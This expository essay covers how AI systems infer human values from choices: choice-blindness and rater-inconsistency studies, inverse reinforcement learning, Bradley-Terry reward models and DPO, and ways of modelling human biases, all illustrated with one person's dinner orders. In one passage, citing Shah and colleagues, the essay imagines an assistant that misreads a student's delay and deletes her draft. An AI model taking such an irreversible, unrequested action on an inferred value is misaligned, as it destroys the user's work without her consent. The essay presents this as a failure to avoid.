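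*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to tell us. The objection seems partly right, since a shopper who can't explain her choice may still report correctly that she likes the stockings. An assistant can repeat Ana's usual order without knowing her reasons, but it needs them to order for her when the menu changes.

In the original choice-blindness experiment, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, handed them the other one, and asked why they had picked it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps, and they often gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

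Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a clipboard. A lightly glued slip of paper then came away, reversing the meaning of some statements but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be allowed to. When asked to explain two of these reversed answers, 69% of people accepted at least one as their own. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

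This looks like evidence that people had no settled view, but they were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly. Even so, they missed nearly a third of the reversals on statements they had rated at either extreme of the scale. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current political issues. People who believed they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice reversals than others.

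In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. They suspected that many people notice such swaps and say nothing. Participants objected aloud to 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later explained the trick, participants picked out most of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention, as pupils do when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted that they had made up reasons for them.

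Those eight hid what they knew because they didn't want to disrupt the experiment. Picking out the swaps afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems that someone noticed them at the time, because a person who knows about the trick can work out from memory which pictures she didn't choose. The pupil measurements help to address this problem. But in a second experiment with black-and-white faces, participants later recognised only 29% of the swaps that they had not mentioned. Failure to report noticed swaps therefore explains much of choice blindness for distinctive photographs but less of it for similar faces. It also seems a poor explanation of the results from the park, where Hall and colleagues asked participants repeatedly afterwards whether anything had felt wrong and learned of few further detections.

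### Raters who contradict themselves

These findings matter for language models because developers train them on the judgments of paid raters. Wu asked 50 people online to choose the better of two AI answers, as such raters do, and then to explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

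Wu made the swap after people had recorded their choice, which nobody does in ordinary training, so the result doesn't show that 91% of raters' labels are wrong. It does show that a developer can't check a label by asking the rater to justify it. In another experiment, Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a reward model. The model's accuracy on a standard test fell by less than one percentage point, so developers could easily miss that many reversed labels.

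The most direct way to find out whether raters have settled preferences is to ask them the same thing twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked for this in two existing collections of ratings, where some people had happened to rate the same or very similar material more than once. They counted a difference of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency. The typical rater was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs in one collection, PRISM, and on about a third in the other, PluriHarms.

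For example, one rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, although the requests differed mainly in their technical wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given the same exchange very different scores. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no preference behind them, like the scores for the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For instance, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model may seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real opinion that was still forming. The researchers accept that non-attitudes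 and constructed preferences overlap, so these numbers depend heavily on judgment. The distinction still matters because a developer should discard a non-attitude but can learn something from a constructed preference.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points out of 100, so developers can't remove the effect of inconsistency just by averaging ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

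The filtered verdicts may still be wrong. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering produces better models. Their result shows that a seemingly technical choice about data cleaning can change which prompts a model learns to treat as harmful.

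Repeating questions also won't reveal when raters understand a word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently. To find these differences, researchers have to ask people what they understood by the word. The setting of a question can matter as much as its wording. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, asked whether someone should divert a threat from five people to one. People thought it more right for a passenger to act than a bystander when the threat was a runaway train, but more right for an audience member to act than a contestant when the threat was the loss of £200,000 in a game show.

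### Whether pressure reveals values or distorts them

When people's words and choices conflict, the choices may seem more trustworthy. Generosity costs nothing in an imagined task, and people can describe the person they would like to be. Real stakes also seem to make people's answers less arbitrary. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that an anchor, a number that pulls people's valuations towards it, has this effect only when the purchase is imaginary. The paper also notes evidence that valuations made with real money predict market behaviour better.

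The Amsterdam experiment can support the same view, because the pressure on the students was mild. They could leave without penalty by saying no once. They made the final decision alone, after time to think, and the people they put at risk were their own friends. If they valued their friends' safety above a stranger's approval, they could easily have refused.

But if obeying revealed a lack of concern for others, the students who obeyed should have differed from those who refused. The researchers tested six personality traits, including honesty and humility. They also used nine choices about dividing outcomes between oneself and someone else to measure social value orientation, which is whether a person tends to favour the joint result or their own. Neither the traits nor social value orientation differed significantly between the students who obeyed, refused and reported. This is only weak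 evidence that the situation mattered more than the students' values, because a comparison with 21 refusers and 14 reporters could miss real differences. The researchers wanted a sample of more than 250.

Nine students are more informative because, within a few minutes, they both wrote the message recommending the experiment to their friends and complained about it to the ethics committee on an anonymous form. A system that saw only the message would conclude that they supported the study. The message was their visible choice and also a false report, so the anonymous form is surely better evidence of what they thought.

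A choice also has many possible explanations, even when nobody is hiding anything. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) criticises psychologists who treat an answer to a trolley problem as a sign of one of two kinds of moral reasoning. That inference works only if people never reason in any other way, each kind of reasoning always leads to one particular answer, and nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants pull the lever and half don't, they might be reasoning in two different ways, but they might also all be guessing, or all be reasoning in the same way and making mistakes half the time.

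Obedience, too, can have several motives. A student might have written the message out of deference, in hope of the paid work the experimenter had hinted at, or because she assumed the university would never allow a dangerous study. Some who obeyed said afterwards that they had done what the experimenter expected of them, but Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study is a reason not to rely much on such explanations.

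How much weight to give a choice made under pressure depends on what the system is meant to infer. To predict what Ana will order at eight, when she is tired, her orders on other tired evenings are better evidence than anything she says at noon. They are weaker evidence about what she would want help with, because she can hold a value and still be too tired to act on it. In the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, the people with real money kept £12.52 but gave up £7.48 to spare a stranger pain. They cared about the stranger, though much less than the readers had said they would. The researchers could see this because the task let people give up a little at a time, whereas a single choice between salad and pizza is all or nothing. Ana's assistant could learn more from how much extra she will pay, or how much longer she will wait, to have the salad.

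## Inferring values from choices

The more reliably Ana orders what she values, the more the assistant can learn about her from a pizza order. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's values produce her choices. The assistant can use this model to calculate how much each order should change its belief about what Ana values.

### Ana's four dinners

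Suppose that on four evenings Ana orders pizza three times and salad once. For simplicity, suppose also that the assistant considers only two reward functions. Under "health first", a salad is worth 1 more to her than a pizza, and under "taste first" it is worth 1 less. The assistant has no reason to favour either, so it gives each a prior probability of 50%.

Next it needs the probability of each order under each candidate. If Ana always chose what she valued more, the salad would rule out taste first and the pizzas would rule out health first, leaving nothing. Researchers therefore usually assume noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

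P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β measures how closely choices follow values. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β rises, the best option becomes almost certain. With two options, only the gap between their values matters. If β = 1 and the gap is 1, Ana picks the better option with probability e / (e + 1), or 73.1%.

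Under taste first, then, each pizza has a probability of 0.731 and the salad 0.269. The assistant treats the four orders as independent and multiplies: 0.731³ × 0.269 is about 0.105. Under health first, the same orders have a probability of 0.269³ × 0.731, or about 0.014. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a posterior belief about the reward function R:

P(R | choices) = P(choices | R) × P(R) / P(choices)

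Dividing by P(choices), the total probability of the orders across all the candidates, makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Because the priors are equal, the odds for taste first are e², or 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. If the assistant had started with odds of 4 to 1 for health first, the same orders would have raised the probability of taste first to only 65%.

Each pizza multiplies the odds by e and each salad divides them by e, so ten pizzas and eight salads would also give 88% for taste first. That seems wrong for someone who apparently hardly cares which she gets. It happens because the procedure can only divide probability among the candidates on its list, and neither of them represents indifference. If the assistant adds a third candidate, under which Ana is indifferent, and starts with equal priors, those eighteen dinners make indifference the most probable at 74%. Her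 actual four dinners would give 58% for taste first, 34% for indifference and 8% for health first.

The choice of β matters even more. With the original two candidates and equal priors, the same four dinners give these results:

| β | Chance that Ana picks the better option | Odds for taste first | Probability of taste first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
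| 3 | 95.3% | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |

A designer should learn little from four dinners if they think Ana orders almost at random, but should be nearly certain of her values if they think she rarely makes mistakes. The four dinners don't show which assumption is right. Averaged over the two candidates, the probability of seeing three pizzas and one salad, in any order, is 25% at β = 0.2, 24% at β = 1 and 8% at β = 3. This is evidence against β = 3 but barely distinguishes β = 0.2 from β = 1. The assistant could give β its own prior and infer it along with Ana's values, but it would need many more dinners.

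*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) argues for the formula by considering a person whose choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. The formula gives the probabilities of her choices without assuming anything else about her, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. But the formula treats her errors as random, so it will mislead the assistant if tiredness pushes Ana towards pizza every time.

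### Acting on the result

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved that the assistant does better on average by pursuing the probability-weighted mean of the candidate reward functions than by ordering the option that scores highest under the most probable one. Russell gives the same rule for a machine with nothing more to learn.

Suppose the pizzeria adds a vegetable pizza that Ana has never been offered. Under taste first, ordinary pizza scores 1, salad 0 and the vegetable pizza 0.9. Under health first, salad scores 1, ordinary pizza 0 and the vegetable pizza 0.9. With taste first at 88% and health first at 12%, the expected scores are 0.88 for ordinary pizza, 0.12 for salad and 0.9 for the vegetable pizza. The assistant should order the vegetable pizza, although neither candidate ranks it first.

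### From single choices to whole plans

Many choices affect later ones. If Ana orders a large pizza on Monday, she has leftovers on Tuesday and less money on Friday. Researchers model such choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards if she acts as well as possible.

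Ng and Russell's method from 2000 requires that, in every state, the observed action lead to at least as much expected reward as any other action. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that, with a finite number of states, this requirement is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, which linear programming can solve. The program includes Ng and Russell's preference for reward functions that make the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. It also penalises large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero.

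That version requires knowing what the person would do in every state. Ng and Russell also gave a version for the more realistic case in which the observer has only a record of some behaviour. It describes each state by a few features, such as a car's average speed, and starts with random weights on them. It computes the best policy for those weights, adjusts the weights so that the observed behaviour outscores every policy computed so far by as much as possible, and repeats.

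If all four of Ana's evenings count as the same state, the original requirement allows only reward functions that value pizza and salad equally, because both of her orders must be optimal. Ramachandran and Amir removed this difficulty by replacing the requirement with noisy rationality, the assumption that an action becomes more probable as its long-run value rises. An occasional bad choice then lowers a candidate reward function's probability without eliminating it.

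Ramachandran and Amir's method also returns a full posterior over reward functions instead of one answer. In their example, an expert repeatedly takes an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour, so a method that must pick one reward function does so more or less arbitrarily. They showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. When the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be near zero. The posterior often has several peaks, though, and the highest may be a poor summary of the rest.

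The method requires a lot of computation. A problem with hundreds of states has too many possible reward functions to list, so the algorithm takes a random walk through them, spending more time on the more probable ones, and then averages the functions it visited. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of the older method. The "experts" were simulated agents that had stopped learning early or planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so the tests were a fair test of how well the algorithm tolerates imperfect behaviour, but not of how well the formula describes people. According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), researchers had typically used Bayesian methods only on small problems with a few hand-picked features.

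### Scoring whole paths

The Bayesian method applies noise separately to each action, so it can misjudge preferences when some actions lead to more options than others. Suppose Ana first chooses a restaurant and then a dish. The pizzeria has two pizzas she likes, the salad bar has one salad she likes, and all three are worth the same to her. Because the restaurants are equally good, the formula gives each a 50% chance, which means 25% for each pizza and 50% for the salad. If Ana actually orders each dish a third of the time, the assistant will see fewer salads than the formula predicts. With β = 1, it will infer that the salad is worth 0.69 less to her than either pizza.

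Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same problem with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their solution is to apply the formula once to each complete path:

P(path) = exp(total reward along the path) / sum of exp(total reward) over all paths

Equally good paths then have equal probabilities, wherever they branch. The formula has no β because the size of the rewards does its work.

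In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed how to perform nearly as well as an expert, as judged by the expert's own reward function, without necessarily finding that function. Their approach matches the expert's average features, such as miles of motorway per trip, but many different mixtures of behaviour have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by choosing the mixture with the highest entropy, which gives their method its name. This mixture favours no path more than the averages require.

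The algorithm learns the weights by comparing the average features of the observed paths with the averages its current weights predict. If drivers use more motorway than predicted, it raises the weight on motorways. It stops when the two sets of averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records and a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, including road types, speeds and turns, and predicted the drivers' routes on 7,403 other trips. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model came from learning what drivers care about besides time, and less came from modelling whole paths instead of single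 actions.

Scoring paths makes predictions depend on how the options are listed. If the pizzeria lists the same pizza under two names, the formula counts two dinners and predicts that Ana is more likely to choose pizza, although she has no new choice. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a separate option. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues also argued in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) that noise in actions is a poor account of someone who chooses a bad plan and then carries it out faithfully, such as a player who uses her only key on the wrong door.

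### The same formula for comparisons

Jeon and colleagues noticed that the formula applies to much more than demonstrations. Interpreting behaviour requires knowing which options the person had and what each would have led to. If Ana cancels a pizza while the assistant is ordering it, she has chosen an evening without that pizza over an evening with it. The options are often implicit, and a wrong guess about them distorts the inferred values. For example, Ana may have cancelled because a friend offered to cook, an option the assistant had not accounted for.

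When a rater compares two answers from a language model, the options are at least explicit. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the model of choice behind RLHF, usually called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score from the reward model. The formula is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. If answer A scores 1 more than answer B, it predicts that raters will prefer A 73.1% of the time, as with Ana's dinners. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's true value plus a random error, and picks whichever answer seems better at that moment.

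Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen option 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. The calculation has the same form as the one for Ana, but it normally keeps only the best-fitting reward function.

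The formula appears again when developers train the language model on these scores, because they add a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. If k is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r / k). Direct preference optimization (DPO) reverses this relationship to calculate an implied score from the change in an answer's probability, so developers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. For example, if k = 0.5 and training triples the probability of one answer but leaves another unchanged, the first answer's implied score is about 0.55 higher than the second's.

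This model of raters also handles evenly split judgments poorly. If half the raters prefer each answer, the answers may be equally good or the raters may have clicked at random, but the standard formula gives both answers the same score either way. Ghafouri and colleagues' findings about inconsistent raters suggest that this is a problem in practice, because the usual reward model assumes that every rater is equally reliable.

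### Ambiguities that don't matter, and some that do

Many differences between reward functions don't affect what a person should do. Adding 10 to the value of every dinner doesn't change the choice between them, so Zeng and colleagues have to fix the value of one reference option before they can identify a unique reward function. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best plan either.

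A less obvious example is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Suppose a food app gives Ana 5 points for opening the pizzeria's menu and takes 5 away when she leaves it, whether or not she orders. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the bonus and the penalty cancel, so her best plan stays the same. If later points count for less, the designer has to adjust the penalty to match. Infinitely many reward functions differ only in such ways, and an assistant can use any of them.

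Rescaling is less harmless under noisy rationality, because the formula contains only the product of β and value. A gap of 1 with β = 1 predicts the same orders as a gap of 2 with β = 0.5, so the assistant can't tell from Ana's orders whether she cares moderately about dinner and chooses fairly carefully, or cares twice as much and chooses half as carefully. This doesn't matter if the assistant only has to rank dishes for her, but it does if the assistant has to weigh her dinner against somebody else's, or average several candidates, because a candidate with larger numbers has more influence on the average.

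Other ambiguities arise because the person's circumstances haven't varied enough. Suppose pizza always arrives in 20 minutes and salad takes 50. Then "taste first" and a new candidate, "speed first", explain Ana's orders equally well, however many dinners the assistant observes. An evening when the salad bar is faster can help tell them apart. If Ana orders pizza that evening, her order has a probability of 0.731 under taste first and 0.269 under speed first, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of taste first. After three such evenings, the odds are 20 to 1.

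Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version of this for people who choose noisily in a closely related sense. Even perfect knowledge of how someone behaves in one environment isn't enough to identify her reward function, but knowing how she behaves in two sufficiently different environments, or how she pursues the same rewards with two different discount factors, identifies it up to an added constant. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the probabilities from different environments multiply just as those from different evenings do, so the calculation needs no new method.

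An assistant can therefore learn faster by choosing what to observe. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses the starting situation for each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty as much as possible. For example, Ana's assistant might offer her both meals with the same delivery time. All of this assumes that the human model is right, and some questions about her values remain open whatever situations the assistant arranges.

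### Language models as the source and the subject

Developers also train language models on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, this is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The trained model's log-probability for each token is a reward plus a shaping term that cancels when summed over the whole answer. Developers can therefore extract a reward for every token from a model trained only to imitate.

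Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, wanted a reward people could read. They described each answer by eight features, including its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topics. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers, and gave an answer more reward the more it resembled a demonstration. As the model improved, they retrained the classifier on its newer answers.

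A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 4,000 demonstrations beat the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%, compared with 82.0% for DPO. Training on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone, weighted equally, lowered it to 73.8%. The weights the classifier inferred from the demonstrations therefore seem to have mattered, and they differed between answers for adults and answers for children. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and another AI model judged the results, so the experiment shows that the technique can recover a useful standard from examples, but not that the standard is what people value.

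In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) make the reward readable in another way. A language model writes candidate reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search improves those that best explain an expert's behaviour. They tested the method on simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions and tasks on Android phones. Code like this could help with the delivery-time problem, since Ana could find and correct a line that gives points for arrival within 30 minutes.

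Researchers have begun to apply the same inference to a language model's choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They recorded 3,194 decisions and, with β = 1, inferred how much the model valued each position. In held-out cases, the inferred values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves when it reasoned before moving and 29.2% when it had to move at once. With four possible moves, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

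In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Hitting a wall leaves the agent where it was, so if the agent did this often, the procedure would infer that it valued staying put.

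## Allowing for people's mistakes

Noisy rationality allows only for random mistakes, so the assistant concludes that Ana values most whatever she orders most. That inference fails when something keeps leading her to make the same mistake.

Suppose Ana was tired on the three evenings when she ordered pizza and rested on the evening when she ordered salad, and that tiredness shifts her choice towards pizza by 2 units. The assistant adds 2 to the value of pizza when it predicts her orders on tired evenings, but leaves the 2 out when it works out what she values. With β = 1, her possible orders now have these probabilities:

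| Order | Under taste first | Under health first | Effect on the odds for taste first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza when tired | 95.3% | 73.1% | Multiplies them by 1.3 |
| Salad when tired | 4.7% | 26.9% | Divides them by 5.7 |
| Pizza when rested | 73.1% | 26.9% | Multiplies them by 2.7 |
| Salad when rested | 26.9% | 73.1% | Divides them by 2.7 |

A tired Ana would probably order pizza whatever she valued, so her pizzas are weak evidence. The probability of her four orders is 0.953³ × 0.269, or about 0.23, if she puts taste first, and 0.731⁴, or about 0.29, if she puts health first. With equal priors, the probability that she puts taste first is 45% instead of 88%.

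The assistant could not have got this result by assuming that Ana is less reliable in general. Lowering β moves the probability that she puts taste first towards 50%, but never below it as long as she orders more pizzas than salads. If the assistant ignores tiredness, observing more dinners can make its error worse. Suppose Ana does put health first. She will then order about 22 pizzas and 8 salads on thirty tired evenings. From these orders, an assistant that allows for tiredness reaches odds of about 3,200 to 1 that she puts health first, while one that ignores it reaches odds of 1.2 million to 1 that she puts taste first.

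### Writing the bias into the human model

The most direct remedy is to include the mistake in the human model, as the assistant did with tiredness. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. False beliefs are fairly simple to add. If someone walks to a noodle shop that has closed, the program allows for the possibility that she thought it was open, and predicts her route from her beliefs instead of the facts.

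They used hyperbolic discounting to model abandoned plans. It divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so someone offered the choice prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

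Evans and colleagues applied this to a simulated person crossing a small grid to find lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a doughnut shop. A "naive" planner takes that route expecting to walk past the shop, but gives in on reaching it. A "sophisticated" planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Given the observed route, the program calculates the probability of each combination of values, beliefs, discount rates, planning styles and noise. From the naive route, it infers either that the person's choices are very noisy or that she values the cafe more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

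In another test, the person ended up at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three and took the long route to the cafe on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the cafe trip only as noise.

To check such inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split. A group of 120 people who had already seen evidence that she liked the cafe gave clearer support, since they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of both routes. Agreement with human judges shows that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but people also misread one another, and Evans and colleagues wanted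 a better standard.

It also matters where in a person's thinking the mistake happens. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, separately modelled mistaken goals, short-sighted plans and slips in carrying out a plan. In one of their puzzles, a player wastes a key on the first door and can no longer reach the red gem she wants. Human observers and the new model both recognised her goal as soon as she opened that door. The noisily rational model shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one she could still reach without a key. Across two sets of puzzles, the new model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 and 0.86. In the second set, though, the noisily rational model did well when the player undid a planning mistake within a move or two, so a designer may not need an elaborate model for such brief mistakes.

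Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, took the same approach to attention. They simulated drivers in recorded traffic scenes and estimated the drivers' attentional biases from how they drove.

All these methods require the designer to know which bias to include. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline, probably because she underestimated the work. An assistant that attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again. This example comes from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), which tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance.

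### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. The network takes a map and a reward function and predicts the person's actions, including the mistakes she tends to make. To infer what she wants in a new task, the researchers keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the predicted actions match hers.

Because behaviour alone can't separate a bias from a value, the researchers assumed in every version that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that they knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or that her planning was close to optimal. For example, if Ana's doctor has told her to avoid fatty food in the week before a blood test and she means to comply, her assistant might know her goal for that week. It could then learn from any pizzas she orders how tiredness affects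 her choices, and apply this to ordinary weeks.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated people in small mazes. Some planned optimally, and others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or too cautious about risks. The researchers tested each type with and without random noise. The score is the percentage of the available reward that a system would collect by acting on the values it inferred.

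| Human model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 67% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned, assuming near-optimal planning | 86% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 90% |

The method that assumed near-optimal planning depended on that assumption. Its score fell to 3% when the researchers removed the step that started the network off as an optimal planner.

The neural network was also an imperfect planner. When the simulated person planned optimally, the learned models scored about 87%, whereas an exact calculation scored 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their detailed results support that conclusion only for simulated people who chose without random noise, for whom the exact calculation scored at least 87% even when it ignored their biases. When hyperbolic discounters also chose noisily,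 that calculation scored only about 48%, while the model learned from known goals scored about 99%. Real people are surely noisy as well as biased, so learning the bias looks more promising than the researchers suggested. But they tested no real people, and they considered it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks. Tiredness may not affect how Ana shops for clothes in the way it affects her dinner orders.

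Some mistakes fade as a person learns what she likes. Ana's first orders from a new restaurant are partly experiments. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from such choices. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can do well by treating her latest choice as her favourite. But under that assumption alone, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she likes everything else. Such a guarantee requires a stronger assumption. For example, the observer might assume that she chooses noisily, based on estimates of her own tastes that become accurate over time. It can then estimate her values from how often she chooses each option.

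### Adjusting reliability case by case

A developer with thousands of raters may have too little data to model how each of them thinks. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead gave each comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and the method sets

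β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. A comparison that the judge trusts gets a β near 1, and a suspect one gets a β near 0 and has little effect on the reward model.

In the Linda problem, a classic example, people read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice. Most then think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater gets a low β for preferring an answer with this error and otherwise keeps a high β.

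Horter and colleagues used a collection of about 29,000 questions, each with a sound answer and one that reflects a known bias. They labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four, and trained a language model on these labels. Before this training, the model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training reduced this to about 1.7%, whether the fixed β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, but training with adjusted values raised it to 67.6%. As with Ana's pizzas, lowering everyone's assumed reliability equally did not correct an error that most of the data shared.

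The method's benefit depends on how accurately the judge detects bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of sound answers by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The raters' errors were also simulated, and the questions had correct answers, unlike a question such as what to have for dinner. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrides people's stated preferences.

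In Ana's case, a judge that attributed her pizzas to tiredness might lower β to 0.2 for those three orders and leave it at 1 for the salad. The probability of taste first would then be 40%, close to the 45% from the full calculation. The two methods differ more if she orders a salad when tired. A judge that lowered β for every tired evening would give that salad almost no weight, although it is the most informative order she could make. Horter and colleagues partly avoid this problem by judging the chosen answer rather than the situation. With their method, the salad would keep a β near 1 and divide the odds for taste first by about 2.7, compared with 5.7 in the full bias model.

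### What mistakes can reveal

Ana's choice of salad is more informative when she is tired because she made it despite being tempted by pizza. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biases often help in this way, provided the observer models them correctly. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and hyperbolic discounting. With enough data, all but one of them could, at some strength, make values easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

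Rational behaviour can be uninformative because the same action may be best under many different reward functions. In one simulated merge, a driver who planned far ahead slipped in between two other cars, however much she cared about speed. A short-sighted driver did the same if speed mattered little to her, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. Watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about what she valued, compared with less than 1% for the far-sighted driver.

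When the observer treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than its prior. In those cases, it would have done better to ignore her behaviour. The same thing happened over Ana's thirty tired evenings, when the assistant that ignored tiredness went from even odds to near certainty about the wrong answer.

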